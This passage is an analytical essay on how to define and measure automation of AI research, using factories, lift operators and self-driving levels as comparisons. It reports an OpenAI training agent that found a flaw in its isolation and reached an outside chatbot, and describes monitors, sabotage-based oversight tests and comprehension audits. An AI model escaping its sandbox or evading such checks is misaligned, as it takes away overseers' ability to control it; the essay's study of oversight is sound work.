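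Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practise on simulators. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so training has to teach general strategies. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need help, may require the most spending on training. Bainbridge also warned that the first automated plants relied on former manual operators, whose successors would lack that experience. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

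If an AI company kept researchers only to handle rare failures, they would lose their skills, as code reviewers do when they stop writing code. The removal loss would then fall even if the AI had not improved.

### Measuring unattended time

"Runs without people" usually describes a factory floor during certain hours. At Drachten, the description excluded nearly all of the 1,500 employees. An AI company whose agents worked alone from Friday evening to Monday morning could make a similar claim, even if its researchers spent the rest of the week planning the work and sorting out the results. To compare such a claim with one about the whole company, we would need to know which people were absent and for how long.

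A company can measure unattended running time, which is how long a system maintains a stated rate and quality of output without anyone stepping in. Unlike an AI system's time horizon, it is measured in elapsed time and can apply to a whole organisation.

How long a factory can run unattended depends on how much of it has to keep running. Suppose each robot cell has a fault that needs a person once every 300 hours on average, and faults occur at random. The chance of running for t hours without one is e^(−t/300), which is 82% for a 60-hour weekend and 9% for 30 days (720 hours). Tsukuba has 13 systems of cells. If each system had this fault rate, the chance that all 13 ran through the weekend would be 7%, although the plant would usually lose just a few cells and continue with the rest. A company could therefore report a month-long run by its best cell even if people had to come in most weekends.

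How long a factory can run unattended also depends on how much material it stores. A machine that runs out of metal after 72 hours stops, however reliable it is, and a bigger warehouse would extend the run without making the machine more capable. Seisanzai Japan's *Next-generation smart factory with 30% increase in MC production capacity* (2019) reports unmanned operation for up to 72 hours at a new machine-tool factory, a tenth of what FANUC had claimed 17 years earlier. The technology wasn't necessarily worse, because a company whose staff come in every Monday anyway gains little from being able to run for a month.

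AI research needs a supply of projects as a factory needs metal, so a fair test of full automation would have to continue after the agents finished the projects that people left for them. The test would also have to count remote help, since a researcher who answers agents' questions from home is as much a part of the process as the operators two kilometres from the ore plant.

### Where the comparison fails

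Factories are easier to automate than research because they make a known product repeatedly. Siemens, which sells factory software, says lights-out production is easy to set up for simple mass production of a standard product on a fixed schedule. Engineers can specify in advance what makes a good shaver and fix recurring faults one by one. In research, every new experiment is like switching a production line to a new product, and often nobody knows what the correct result would look like. Judging by factories alone, we might expect AI research to need people for a long time.

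A robot that assembles shavers can't redesign the shaver line. FANUC's robots build other robots, but its engineers develop the next model, and the company spent about 47 billion yen on research and development in the year to March 2025. Xiaomi says its factory's software fixes problems and improves its own processes, but the plant still needs people for maintenance. In AI research, agents can already do some of the equivalent work, such as finding the setting that crashed Anthropic's training jobs. Better agents could take over repair, changeover and the design of the research process itself, the kinds of work that have kept people employed around lights-out factories.

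Software is also easier to repair than machinery. Agents can copy a failing program, try ten fixes at once and go back to an earlier version if none works, while a jammed press needs a person or a capable robot to clear it. The data centre that runs the software is more like an ordinary factory, and whether its technicians count as part of AI research depends on how broadly that research is defined.

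If agents redesign their own research process, Bainbridge's problem gets worse. An operator who returns to a shaver line after a year will probably recognise most of it, but a researcher returning to an AI company might find a training system that no person designed, and would have to learn how it worked before trying to repair it.

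## Human roles kept by choice or by law

Buildings kept employing lift operators after lifts could run without them, but for less time than people often suppose. Until 1950, operators in tall buildings still did some work that the machinery could not. In the 1890s Otis sold lifts that passengers could work by pressing a button, but these suited houses and small apartment blocks. In a busy office tower, the operator controlled the speed, lined the car up with each floor and chose which calls to answer. Otis automated much of that work in 1924, leaving the operator to press the buttons and close the doors. In 1950 it installed operatorless lifts in a large office building in Dallas.

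After 1950, owners who kept their lift operators did so for reasons such as service, habit and reassuring nervous passengers. New York's transit agency still had attendants in the lifts at several deep subway stations in the 2000s. It tried to remove them in 2004 but kept one at each station after passengers objected.

Whether AI could do the work without humans is a separate question from whether a company has removed them. A company may keep people its AI doesn't need, as the transit agency did, or remove people it still needs, as General Motors did in the 1980s.

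### What the remaining people do

A person who stays in an otherwise automated process may affect it in very different ways. Measuring how often they change the decision and how long they delay the work helps to tell these roles apart.

| Role | How often the decision changes | Cost in delay |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | Never, even when the proposal is bad | Usually short, but all of it is wasted |
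| Rare veto | Seldom | Small on average, large when someone uses it |
| Approval that adds information | Regularly | The time it takes to find something out |
| Legal responsibility | Perhaps never | As long as the person needs before daring to sign |

A reviewer who has approved everything so far may still be a real check. Someone who would reject 2% of proposals has a 36% chance of approving 50 in a row. The company could test the reviewer by secretly including proposals with a serious known flaw. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a similar way to test the systems that oversee AI research, which is to tell an AI to sabotage experiments and see whether anything catches it.

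The number of vetoes understates the effect of veto power, because people improve or withdraw proposals they expect to be vetoed. OpenAI's nonprofit board has a safety committee that can halt the release of a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's duties as a nonprofit, quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testifying in court that the committee had formally requested a delay "two times". On many other occasions, it had asked questions or wanted more data before its final review. Those questions and requests for data may have mattered more than the two formal requests for a delay.

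An approval step that adds information improves the proposals. To check this, the company can record what the AI would have done without the reviewer and later have someone judge both versions without knowing which is which. If the judge prefers the reviewed versions, the reviewer is doing a residual task, so the company hasn't finished automating its research.

Some roles exist so that a court or regulator has someone to hold to account. If any competent person would have signed the same papers, only a change in the law, not better AI, can make the role unnecessary. Being responsible may still make people check more carefully, and someone who at first signed as a formality might start checking the work if they risked prison. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and deferred less to automation.

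The share of time lost to approvals depends on how fast the rest of the work is. If the AI works for T days between approvals and each approval stops all work for d days, waiting takes up d/(T + d) of the time. A two-day approval after every 90 days of work takes up about 2% of the time. If better AI shortens those 90 days to eight, the same approval takes up 20%, and the company has a much stronger reason to drop it.

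### Reviews and outside evaluators at AI companies

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. The review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence isn't good enough. During research the model stays in an isolated environment. Once staff use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, which OpenAI regards as a large change in risk.

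These reviews are designed to add information. Before staff can use a new model, OpenAI tests the model's alignment, partly by replaying records of past work by the company's coding agent to see how the new model behaves. People see far less of what happens within a stage. OpenAI once had 10,000 agents work together on one mathematical problem, and during training agents take many actions that nobody checks individually.

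In September, an OpenAI agent in training found a flaw in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before the company stopped it. The system now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, and calls in security staff at the same time. Taking this decision away from people probably made the research safer, because they had been slow to act and it took little judgement to see that the job should stop.

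People from outside the company can also have a role. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company to assess model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They add information but don't necessarily have a veto. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be required before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. AI could write most of this documentation, so whether the requirement kept people involved would depend on who had to judge the documentation.

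### A wait before new models help to build the next

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow the loop in which AI improves AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he opposes stopping or pausing development but proposes a legal speed limit. Developers could not use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which Amodei says could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

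A waiting period creates a human role only if people use the time to test the new model and can extend the wait when they find something wrong. Otherwise, a laboratory with no human staff could obey the rule by leaving its new model idle while the previous one continues the research.

The wait would also delay research by less than its length suggests, because research would continue in the meantime with a model that is only slightly worse. If all research instead stopped for 60 days after each 90-day build, each generation would take two thirds longer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement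 to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The 14-day version would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, extend the calculation to superintelligence and find that the 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm each other.

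Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has also delayed its next model by six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial". A six-week product delay can be expensive for a company but hardly slow its research. Lifland used a model to estimate that this one delayed dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because other research continued, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

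### Laws, bills and bans

No American law yet requires people to take part in AI research. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The evaluators would provide information to the government, which would hold the veto. Another bill, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

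Approval at release may come too late to affect automated research. Bodkin and colleagues point out that companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them. A company could have its new model build the next one while the public version was still awaiting approval. Evaluators inside the company would be better placed to notice this.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or mark exams. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limitations and can override or stop them. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify well how much those people have to understand. AI research isn't on the list of high-risk uses. Article 2 also exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research, and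 most research, testing and development done before a product goes on the market. A company in Europe could therefore probably automate its whole research process without breaching article 14, though it would have other duties for the models it sold.

Some people want to ban recursive self-improvement (RSI). Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called such a ban a priority for the next Congress in November, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). A ban needs a definition, and the obvious ones are either too broad or too easy to evade. For years, AI companies have used models to filter data and speed up the operations their chips perform, so a ban on using AI to improve AI would outlaw routine work. Amodei reserves the term "full RSI" for models that build their successors, which build theirs in turn, "without any human intervention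 and understanding". A company could evade a ban that used this definition by having someone press a button once per generation.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, proposed in 2024 that AI should need "explicit human approval and assistance" before copying or improving itself. Requiring "assistance" means a person must do more than sign off, but it would also force a company to keep people working on something AI might do better alone. Bodkin and colleagues quote a researcher from another study who doubted that any precise rule would work: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. That is a fair criticism of rules that depend on whether a human took part, but it seems too pessimistic about rules that set a measurable limit, such as a waiting period.

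### Whether an approval step adds anything

A human approval step can make research both slower and safer, so its effect on output depends on whether output is measured net of accident losses. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 units of progress a year without approvals and 90 with them. The approvals cut the yearly chance of a serious accident from 4% to 1%, and an accident would do as much harm as losing 500 units. Approvals then lower yearly output by 10 units if only progress counts, but raise it from 80 to 85 units if expected accident losses are subtracted.

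| What counts as output | With approvals | Without approvals | Effect of removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress alone | 90 | 100 | 11% gain |
| Progress minus expected harm | 90 − 5 = 85 | 100 − 20 = 80 | 6% loss |

By the first measure, the laboratory has reached Cotra's supremacy because removing the humans raises output, but by the second it would be worse off without them. The approvals give up ten units of progress to lower the risk of an accident by three percentage points, so they are worthwhile if an accident does more than 333 units of damage. Forecasting how fast AI will improve requires the first measure, and deciding whether to keep the approvals requires the second.

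The company and the public may also weigh approvals differently. If half of the 500 units of harm fell on other people, the company would bear only 250, and approvals would no longer be worthwhile for the company. It would have reason to drop them even though keeping them would be better for everyone taken together. This is the usual argument for requiring a safety measure by law.

The approver may not need to be human. An AI that made the same decisions in a minute would keep the safety and recover most of the lost speed. A human approver should be compared with the best AI approver, which may already make better decisions in many cases. The one human advantage that doesn't depend on skill is independence. If a model has learned the wrong goals, a second copy of it may share the fault, so a human approver is a useful check, provided the person understands enough to notice the problem.

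### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should keep such decisions. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Altman had already written with Pachocki that automating everything "is not the future we want". Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

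Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. A few days later, Amodei wrote that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let AI build its own successors without human involvement.

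The leaders named here publicly agreed on more than the headlines suggested, since none argued for giving up human control. But Amodei's distinction is hard to apply to AI research. Training a stronger model is a task that a company might hand to agents like any other, but it could also affect people who had no say in it. Approving a training run means answering both a technical question, whether the run will work, and a political one, whether anybody should have the model. AI could become better than people at answering the technical question without gaining any right to decide the political one.

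### Capability and practice in the same laboratory

A laboratory's AI might do all the research while people approve each large training run and each release. One argument for calling this laboratory fully automated is that its approvals are like the lift attendants of 2004. The company could drop them in an afternoon, perhaps because a rival had done so, without inventing anything first. Officials who waited for the last approver to leave would act too late. For forecasts and warnings, what AI could do matters more than what a company currently allows.

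However, nobody has seen the laboratory run without human approvals. The reviewers may be catching mistakes, in which case the company is crediting its AI with results that depend partly on them. The agents may also behave differently if no person will review their proposals. Calling the research "fully automated" would also lead most people to conclude that nobody can stop it, when people at this laboratory refuse one run in twenty.

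Whether a remaining human role shows a gap in the AI's abilities depends largely on the type of role. A formality or a legal signature is no evidence of a gap. Neither is a veto by someone who doesn't want a model that would work as promised, because that person is deciding what the research should aim for. But if a reviewer blocks a run because it would have failed, or sends back a proposal that then works better, the reviewer has done research that the AI could not. The laboratory's capability is incomplete to that extent, even if the review took only a few minutes.

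A company could separate these effects by running low-risk projects without enforcing the approvals. Reviewers would record what they would have decided and why, the agents would proceed regardless, and the company would later compare the reviewers' decisions with the results. If objections rarely predicted a worse result, the AI could do that kind of work without reviewers. This test would be too risky on a flagship run, where rare failures matter most, so evidence about such runs would remain limited.

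### Approval by people who no longer understand

An approval can turn into a formality without anyone deciding it should. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that colleagues were losing the ability and the will to own research done by models, and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI's output without understanding it is meaningless. Anthropic's definition of work that Claude "leads" includes a human who approves the result but doesn't have to understand it.

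The usual statistics can't detect this decline. Anthropic reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often. This would happen if Claude were improving, which it is, but also if people were losing the knowledge they need to object. The number of approvals that change a decision would fall in both cases.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. In a comprehension audit, an outside auditor picks the research, such as a change to the training recipe, and those people explain it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. They can use AI to find and display the work but not to answer for them. As a group, they must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and how they made their decisions, and be familiar with the results. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does,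 since nobody in the industry can. The auditor gives them little notice, because the aim is to find out what they knew when they approved the work.

The team passes, passes with conditions or fails. After a failure, the company must pause the release of everything that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until someone understands it. If a unit keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw what it has already released.

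Auditors could check only a sample. If 25% of the company's work would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, 17 audits give only a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Auditors who find one failure would therefore learn little about whether the problem is small or widespread. They would need to count the failures, since 17 audits should turn up about four if the failure rate is 25% and about one if it is 5%.

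A team could pass and still release a dangerous model, because understanding how you trained a model doesn't tell you what it will do, so the audits would have to supplement safety tests. They would also limit speed more severely than a veto or a waiting period, because a company could use only as much research as its people could follow. Faster AI would not raise that limit unless it also got better at explaining its work. A laboratory with no human researchers could not send anyone to the meeting, so the auditors would record each piece of work they picked as "Unable to Assess". That rating brings the same restrictions as a failure until the meeting takes place, so for this laboratory the restrictions would be permanent. The proposal therefore forbids full automation in practice, however capable the AI, without having to define recursive self-improvement.

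## What the levels of driving automation teach

Comprehension audits would require people to understand any piece of AI research, however small. The engineers who classify automated cars start with the narrower questions of what conditions the car can drive itself in and who takes over if something goes wrong. SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, has published levels of driving automation since 2014 in a document called J3016. According to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems with more clarity* (2021), the April 2021 edition replaced the one from 2018 but kept its six levels.

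### The six levels

J3016 covers the driving task, which consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to what happens there. It doesn't cover choosing the destination, so a car can be fully automated while its passenger decides where to go. Similarly, AI research can be fully automated under some definitions while people set its final aim.

The levels also differ in their operational design domain and their fallback. The operational design domain is the conditions that a system's makers built it for, such as certain districts of a city in any weather except snow. The fallback is what happens when the system fails or the car is about to leave that domain.

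| Level | Who does the driving | Who takes over when something fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | A person | The person |
| 1, driver assistance | A person, while the system either steers or controls speed | The person |
| 2, partial automation | The system steers and controls speed, and a person watches the road | The person, immediately |
| 3, conditional automation | The system, within its domain | A person, when the system requests it |
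| 4, high automation | The system, within its domain | The system |
| 5, full automation | The system, wherever a typical driver could manage | The system |

The biggest change for the human comes between levels 3 and 4. In a level 3 car, a person can stop watching the road but must be ready to take over. A level 4 car has to reach a safe state by itself, which J3016 calls a minimal risk condition and which usually means stopping somewhere out of the way. Level 4 therefore needs no human driver within stated conditions, and level 5 needs none in any conditions that a driver could manage. A level 5 car could still stop before a flooded road, as a sensible driver would.

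SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) leaves systems that act only for a moment out of its levels. Automatic emergency braking, for example, doesn't raise a car's level, because the driver's role is the same before and after it. Similarly, the system that OpenAI now uses to stop a job when a model reaches the internet makes research safer but doesn't automate any of it.

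### Robotaxis and their remote helpers

Level 4 cars already carry paying passengers. Waymo runs robotaxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and other American cities, and Baidu runs them in Wuhan and elsewhere in China. These cars drive only within set areas, so they are not level 5. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported in March that robotaxis and self-driving trucks were starting to spread across the United States, typically with remote workers helping them through complicated situations.

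Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote helpers don't drive the cars or continuously watch them. When a car's software needs information, it sends a helper a specific request and can use or reject the answer. As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only an American team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle.

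Seventy people on duty around the clock amount to 11,760 hours a week. Waymo's cars gave over 400,000 rides a week, so the helpers were on duty for an average of at most 1.8 minutes per ride. They presumably spent some of that time waiting, but nobody outside the company can say how much. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their helpers intervene, and all seven refused to say, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

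Without that figure, we can't tell how much the service depends on its helpers. Each Waymo car drives about 1,333 miles a week. Suppose a car gets stuck and needs help to continue once every 500 miles, on average. If all the helpers left, only 7% of the cars would still be running after a week. If it happened once every 10,000 miles, 88% would be. Waymo's staffing is compatible with both rates, which imply 8,000 and 400 requests a week.

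### Whether a service with helpers is fully automated

J3016 allows remote advice at level 4 if the car can reach a safe state without it. Several companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars typically pull over if they lose contact with their remote helpers, and his office interprets this as a sign that the cars rely on people. They do rely on people to finish the trip, but a car that always stops safely by itself doesn't rely on them for safety. The driving can therefore be level 4 even though the taxi service is not fully automated.

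This distinction depends on the helpers only giving advice, and on the software rejecting dangerous advice. All seven companies said their software would reject it. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car, which nobody was driving remotely, illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a helper. Tesla also lets its helpers drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, and while they do, a person is driving the car. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, doesn't allow remote driving, according to its letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

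An AI company could make the same distinction. If its agents sometimes ask researchers for advice but can always stop safely without an answer, its experiments may count as level 4. The research programme as a whole may still depend on the advice, so the company should report how often the agents ask for it.

### What the levels leave out

A level describes how designers intended people and the system to share the driving, not how well either does it. SAE International gives the example of a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control, a level 1 feature that adjusts the car's speed. That person still has the role of driver. Similarly, a system designed to need no human is level 4 even if it crashes often. This was deliberate, since SAE International's *J3016 201609* (2016), an earlier edition, was meant to be descriptive rather than normative. A company can therefore truthfully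 announce a level without any evidence that its system is safe.

The level also doesn't reflect the size of the domain. A shuttle that circles a car park at walking pace and a taxi that covers a whole city can both be level 4. A level 2 system that works on most roads may be harder to build than the shuttle. A company could reach level 4 early by choosing a very small domain, then expand it greatly without changing the level.

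Level 3 has a different weakness, because it requires someone who has stopped paying attention to take over just when driving becomes difficult. Bainbridge described the same problem in automated chemical plants. GlobalSpec notes that the 2021 revision clarified the person's role at level 3, but this doesn't help them react faster.

Finally, the early levels focused on the car and the person inside it. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) describes how the standard began with common technical terms and expanded over time to recognise human roles. For example, the 2021 edition distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. From the start, a scale for AI research should include people outside the process, because they are the most likely to remain.

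### A level 4 claim for AI research

A domain for AI research would need at least four limits:

- The kind of project, such as improving a training method when a program can score the result, since agents do worse without a score.
- The computing budget, since an error in a larger experiment wastes more.
- The stakes, meaning what else an error could damage. A small model in an isolated cluster can do less harm than one that can reach the company's source code.
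- The running time, because small errors accumulate and agents may lose track of the original purpose.

The fallback question becomes who acts when an experiment or training run goes wrong. Epoch AI includes this work in its task list under "monitoring runs". At level 2 a researcher would watch the run, and at level 3 an engineer would be on call. At level 4 the agents would have to fix the problem or stop the work safely, even if nobody answered their messages.

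Level 4 requires more than a high success rate. OpenAI estimated that its agents finished 79% of their monitoring tasks without human intervention. The agents could count as level 4 only if, in all of the other 21%, they would have stopped the job safely rather than let a ruined run continue.

A safe stop in research would mean saving the latest version of the model, ending the jobs, freeing the chips and reporting what happened. Stopping can be expensive, since a $200 million training run that lasts 100 days uses $2 million of computing a day. A system that stopped at every oddity would be safe but useless. Stopping also can't undo everything, because a false result may already have gone into another team's model, whereas a car does little further harm once it is parked.

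At Anthropic, AI already does much of the monitoring for dangerous behaviour. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that one system checks agents' actions before they happen. In August, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people see only the 50 or so with the highest priority. But both systems screen for dangerous actions, so a harmless but badly designed experiment could pass them.

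With these pieces, a company could make a claim like this:

> **Example level 4 claim.** Given a written goal and an automatic score, the system does research on post-training methods for language models with up to 8 billion parameters. A project can use up to 5,000 chip-hours and last up to 14 days. It runs in an isolated cluster, and no model or result leaves the cluster before the project ends. Nobody has to watch the work or be on call. If an experiment fails, the system repairs or abandons it. If the project can't continue within these limits, the system saves its work, stops every job within ten minutes and reports the reason.

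People still choose the goal, as passengers choose a destination. They also decide how to score the results, which takes some skill, so the claim covers only part of a research project.

Because a level describes only a design, the company should publish its system's performance record with the claim. It might report that the system met the goal in 210 of 300 projects and stopped safely in the other 90. That record, with no unsafe failures, would suggest that the rate of such failures is below about 1%. If the company later raised the limits to 50,000 chip-hours and 60 days, the level would stay the same, but anyone could see from the new limits how much had changed.

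### Epoch AI's ratings and Anthropic's graph

The main scale for the automation of AI research also runs from 0 to 5. Epoch AI published it with its task list in June 2026 and described the ratings as quite subjective. In September, Anthropic used the scale in an index of its own research and graphed how the share of work at each level had changed.

Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks, collected from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the work, gives the August results. The table adds the driving level that seems closest to each rating.

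| Epoch AI's rating | What it means | Share of Anthropic's AI research | Closest driving level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing | Under 10% for ratings 0 to 2 together | 0 |
| 1, marginal | AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up | | 0 |
| 2, assists | AI speeds up parts, and a person reviews everything | | 1 |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction | 64–74% | 1 or 2 |
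| 4, leads | AI does most of the task from a broad request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% | 2 or 3 |
| 5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | 0% | 4 or 5 |

The two scales use the same numbers but define level 4 differently. In J3016, a person who has to supervise is still the driver, so most of the work that Claude "leads" is closer to driving level 2, and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached the equivalent of driving level 4. IT之家 likens Anthropic's levels to those for cars, which could easily mislead a reader who knows the driving levels into concluding that a quarter of Anthropic's research already needs no human.

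Anthropic's employees are also busier than Waymo's helpers. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for each hour employees worked. If Waymo's cars average 20 miles an hour, they drive about 17 hours for each hour a helper is on duty. The type of work differs even more. Waymo's helpers answer occasional questions, while Anthropic's employees give agents tasks and deal with the results. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees half the working week. Many therefore now build tools to keep track of it. Anthropic's employees are like level 2 drivers who each have to watch several cars.

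A rating of 5 has the opposite problem, since it doesn't distinguish driving levels 4 and 5. Epoch AI's scale doesn't record the conditions under which AI works alone. Dividing research into more than sixty tasks partly makes up for this, because each task is a small domain. But "monitoring runs" might deserve a 5 for an experiment that costs $200 and a 3 for a flagship model's training run.

Epoch AI's scale does have an advantage over J3016, because it records what AI does in practice, which a design level can't show. But this means the rating also depends on company policy. If a company required a person to approve every result, its tasks would stay at 4 even if the approvals never changed anything.

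A rating of 4 also does not mean that AI decides what to research. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the risk of moving from AI that collaborates to AI that leads and makes consequential decisions, such as the direction of research. Under Epoch AI's definition, a person can choose that direction and hand over the rest, so people might still choose every project even if all of Anthropic's work were rated 4.

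These differences affect forecasts too. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated Anthropic's graph and got a date of late 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. That milestone requires AI that works without any human researchers, but the graph shows no work at level 5, so the forecast has to assume how quickly AI will move from leading a task to doing it alone. The growth of level 4 work since February is good evidence of fast progress, but it doesn't establish how long that last step will take.

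### Research leaves its own domain

A robotaxi can stay in its domain for years, because the city's streets change slowly and the software can compare the car's position with a map. Research is supposed to produce new results, so it can more easily lead agents outside the domain in which the company tested them. For example, agents working on post-training might discover that the real obstacle is the model's design, and following up that discovery would take them outside the domain. They also have no equivalent of the map for detecting this. Limits on compute, time and network access are easy to enforce, but the kind of project is hard to define precisely enough for software to detect when it changes.

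Success also moves work out of the Level 4 agents' domain of small computing budgets and low stakes. When a method works in a small model, the company tries it in larger ones and eventually in its flagship. The more valuable the result, the sooner this happens. Level 4 agents could therefore run nearly all of a company's experiments while people still handled the few large runs that turned those experiments into progress.

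AI research has no equivalent of the driving test. A licence examiner can learn a good deal from watching someone drive for half an hour, because ordinary driving relies on a limited set of recurring skills. Robotaxis also produce evidence quickly, since Waymo's alone drive over four million miles a week. Research projects can take months, and even good researchers fail often, so one failure is weak evidence about an AI system's ability. A series of automatically scored tests would help, but it would mostly cover the kinds of project that agents already do best.

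Level 5 is harder still to apply to AI research. For driving, it is defined by the conditions a typical driver could manage, and most drivers can manage most roads. But researchers specialise, so a typical one could not run every project at a frontier company. A company that claimed level 5 would have to say whether it was comparing its AI with a typical researcher, the best specialist in each field, or its whole research staff.

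## Measuring what human researchers still add

A company has to know what its AI can do alone, whichever researchers it compares the AI with. Very few studies measure this. Most measure uplift, which compares the output of people with AI, Y(H, A), to the output of people without it, Y(H, 0). Removal loss also depends on the output of AI alone, Y(0, A).

Suppose two companies each make 10 units of progress a year without AI and 100 with it, so the uplift is tenfold at both. At the first company, the agents stop when nobody gives them a new task, so AI alone would make no progress. At the second, AI alone would make 95 units. The removal loss is 100% at the first company and 5% at the second, but even a perfect uplift study would give the same result for both.

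### Trials that take the AI away

Between February and June 2025, METR ran the best-known randomised trial of uplift. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The result is out of date because the AI tools were far weaker than today's.

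METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 with a warning that they were unreliable (METR, 2026). The trial included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI shortened tasks by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the 47 new developers (15% shorter to 9% longer).

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from joining.

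Holding back the tasks where AI helps most from a trial makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on 60 of them and 80% on the other 40. The true average saving is 38%. If the developer withholds 20 of those 40 tasks, the average saving measured in the trial is 27.5%.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, fixed tasks that developers can't choose, and trials in which each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. The last design would stop developers from withholding tasks, but it might make more of them refuse to take part. All these designs have people doing the work in both groups, so they can't measure removal loss.

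### Asking researchers about their own productivity

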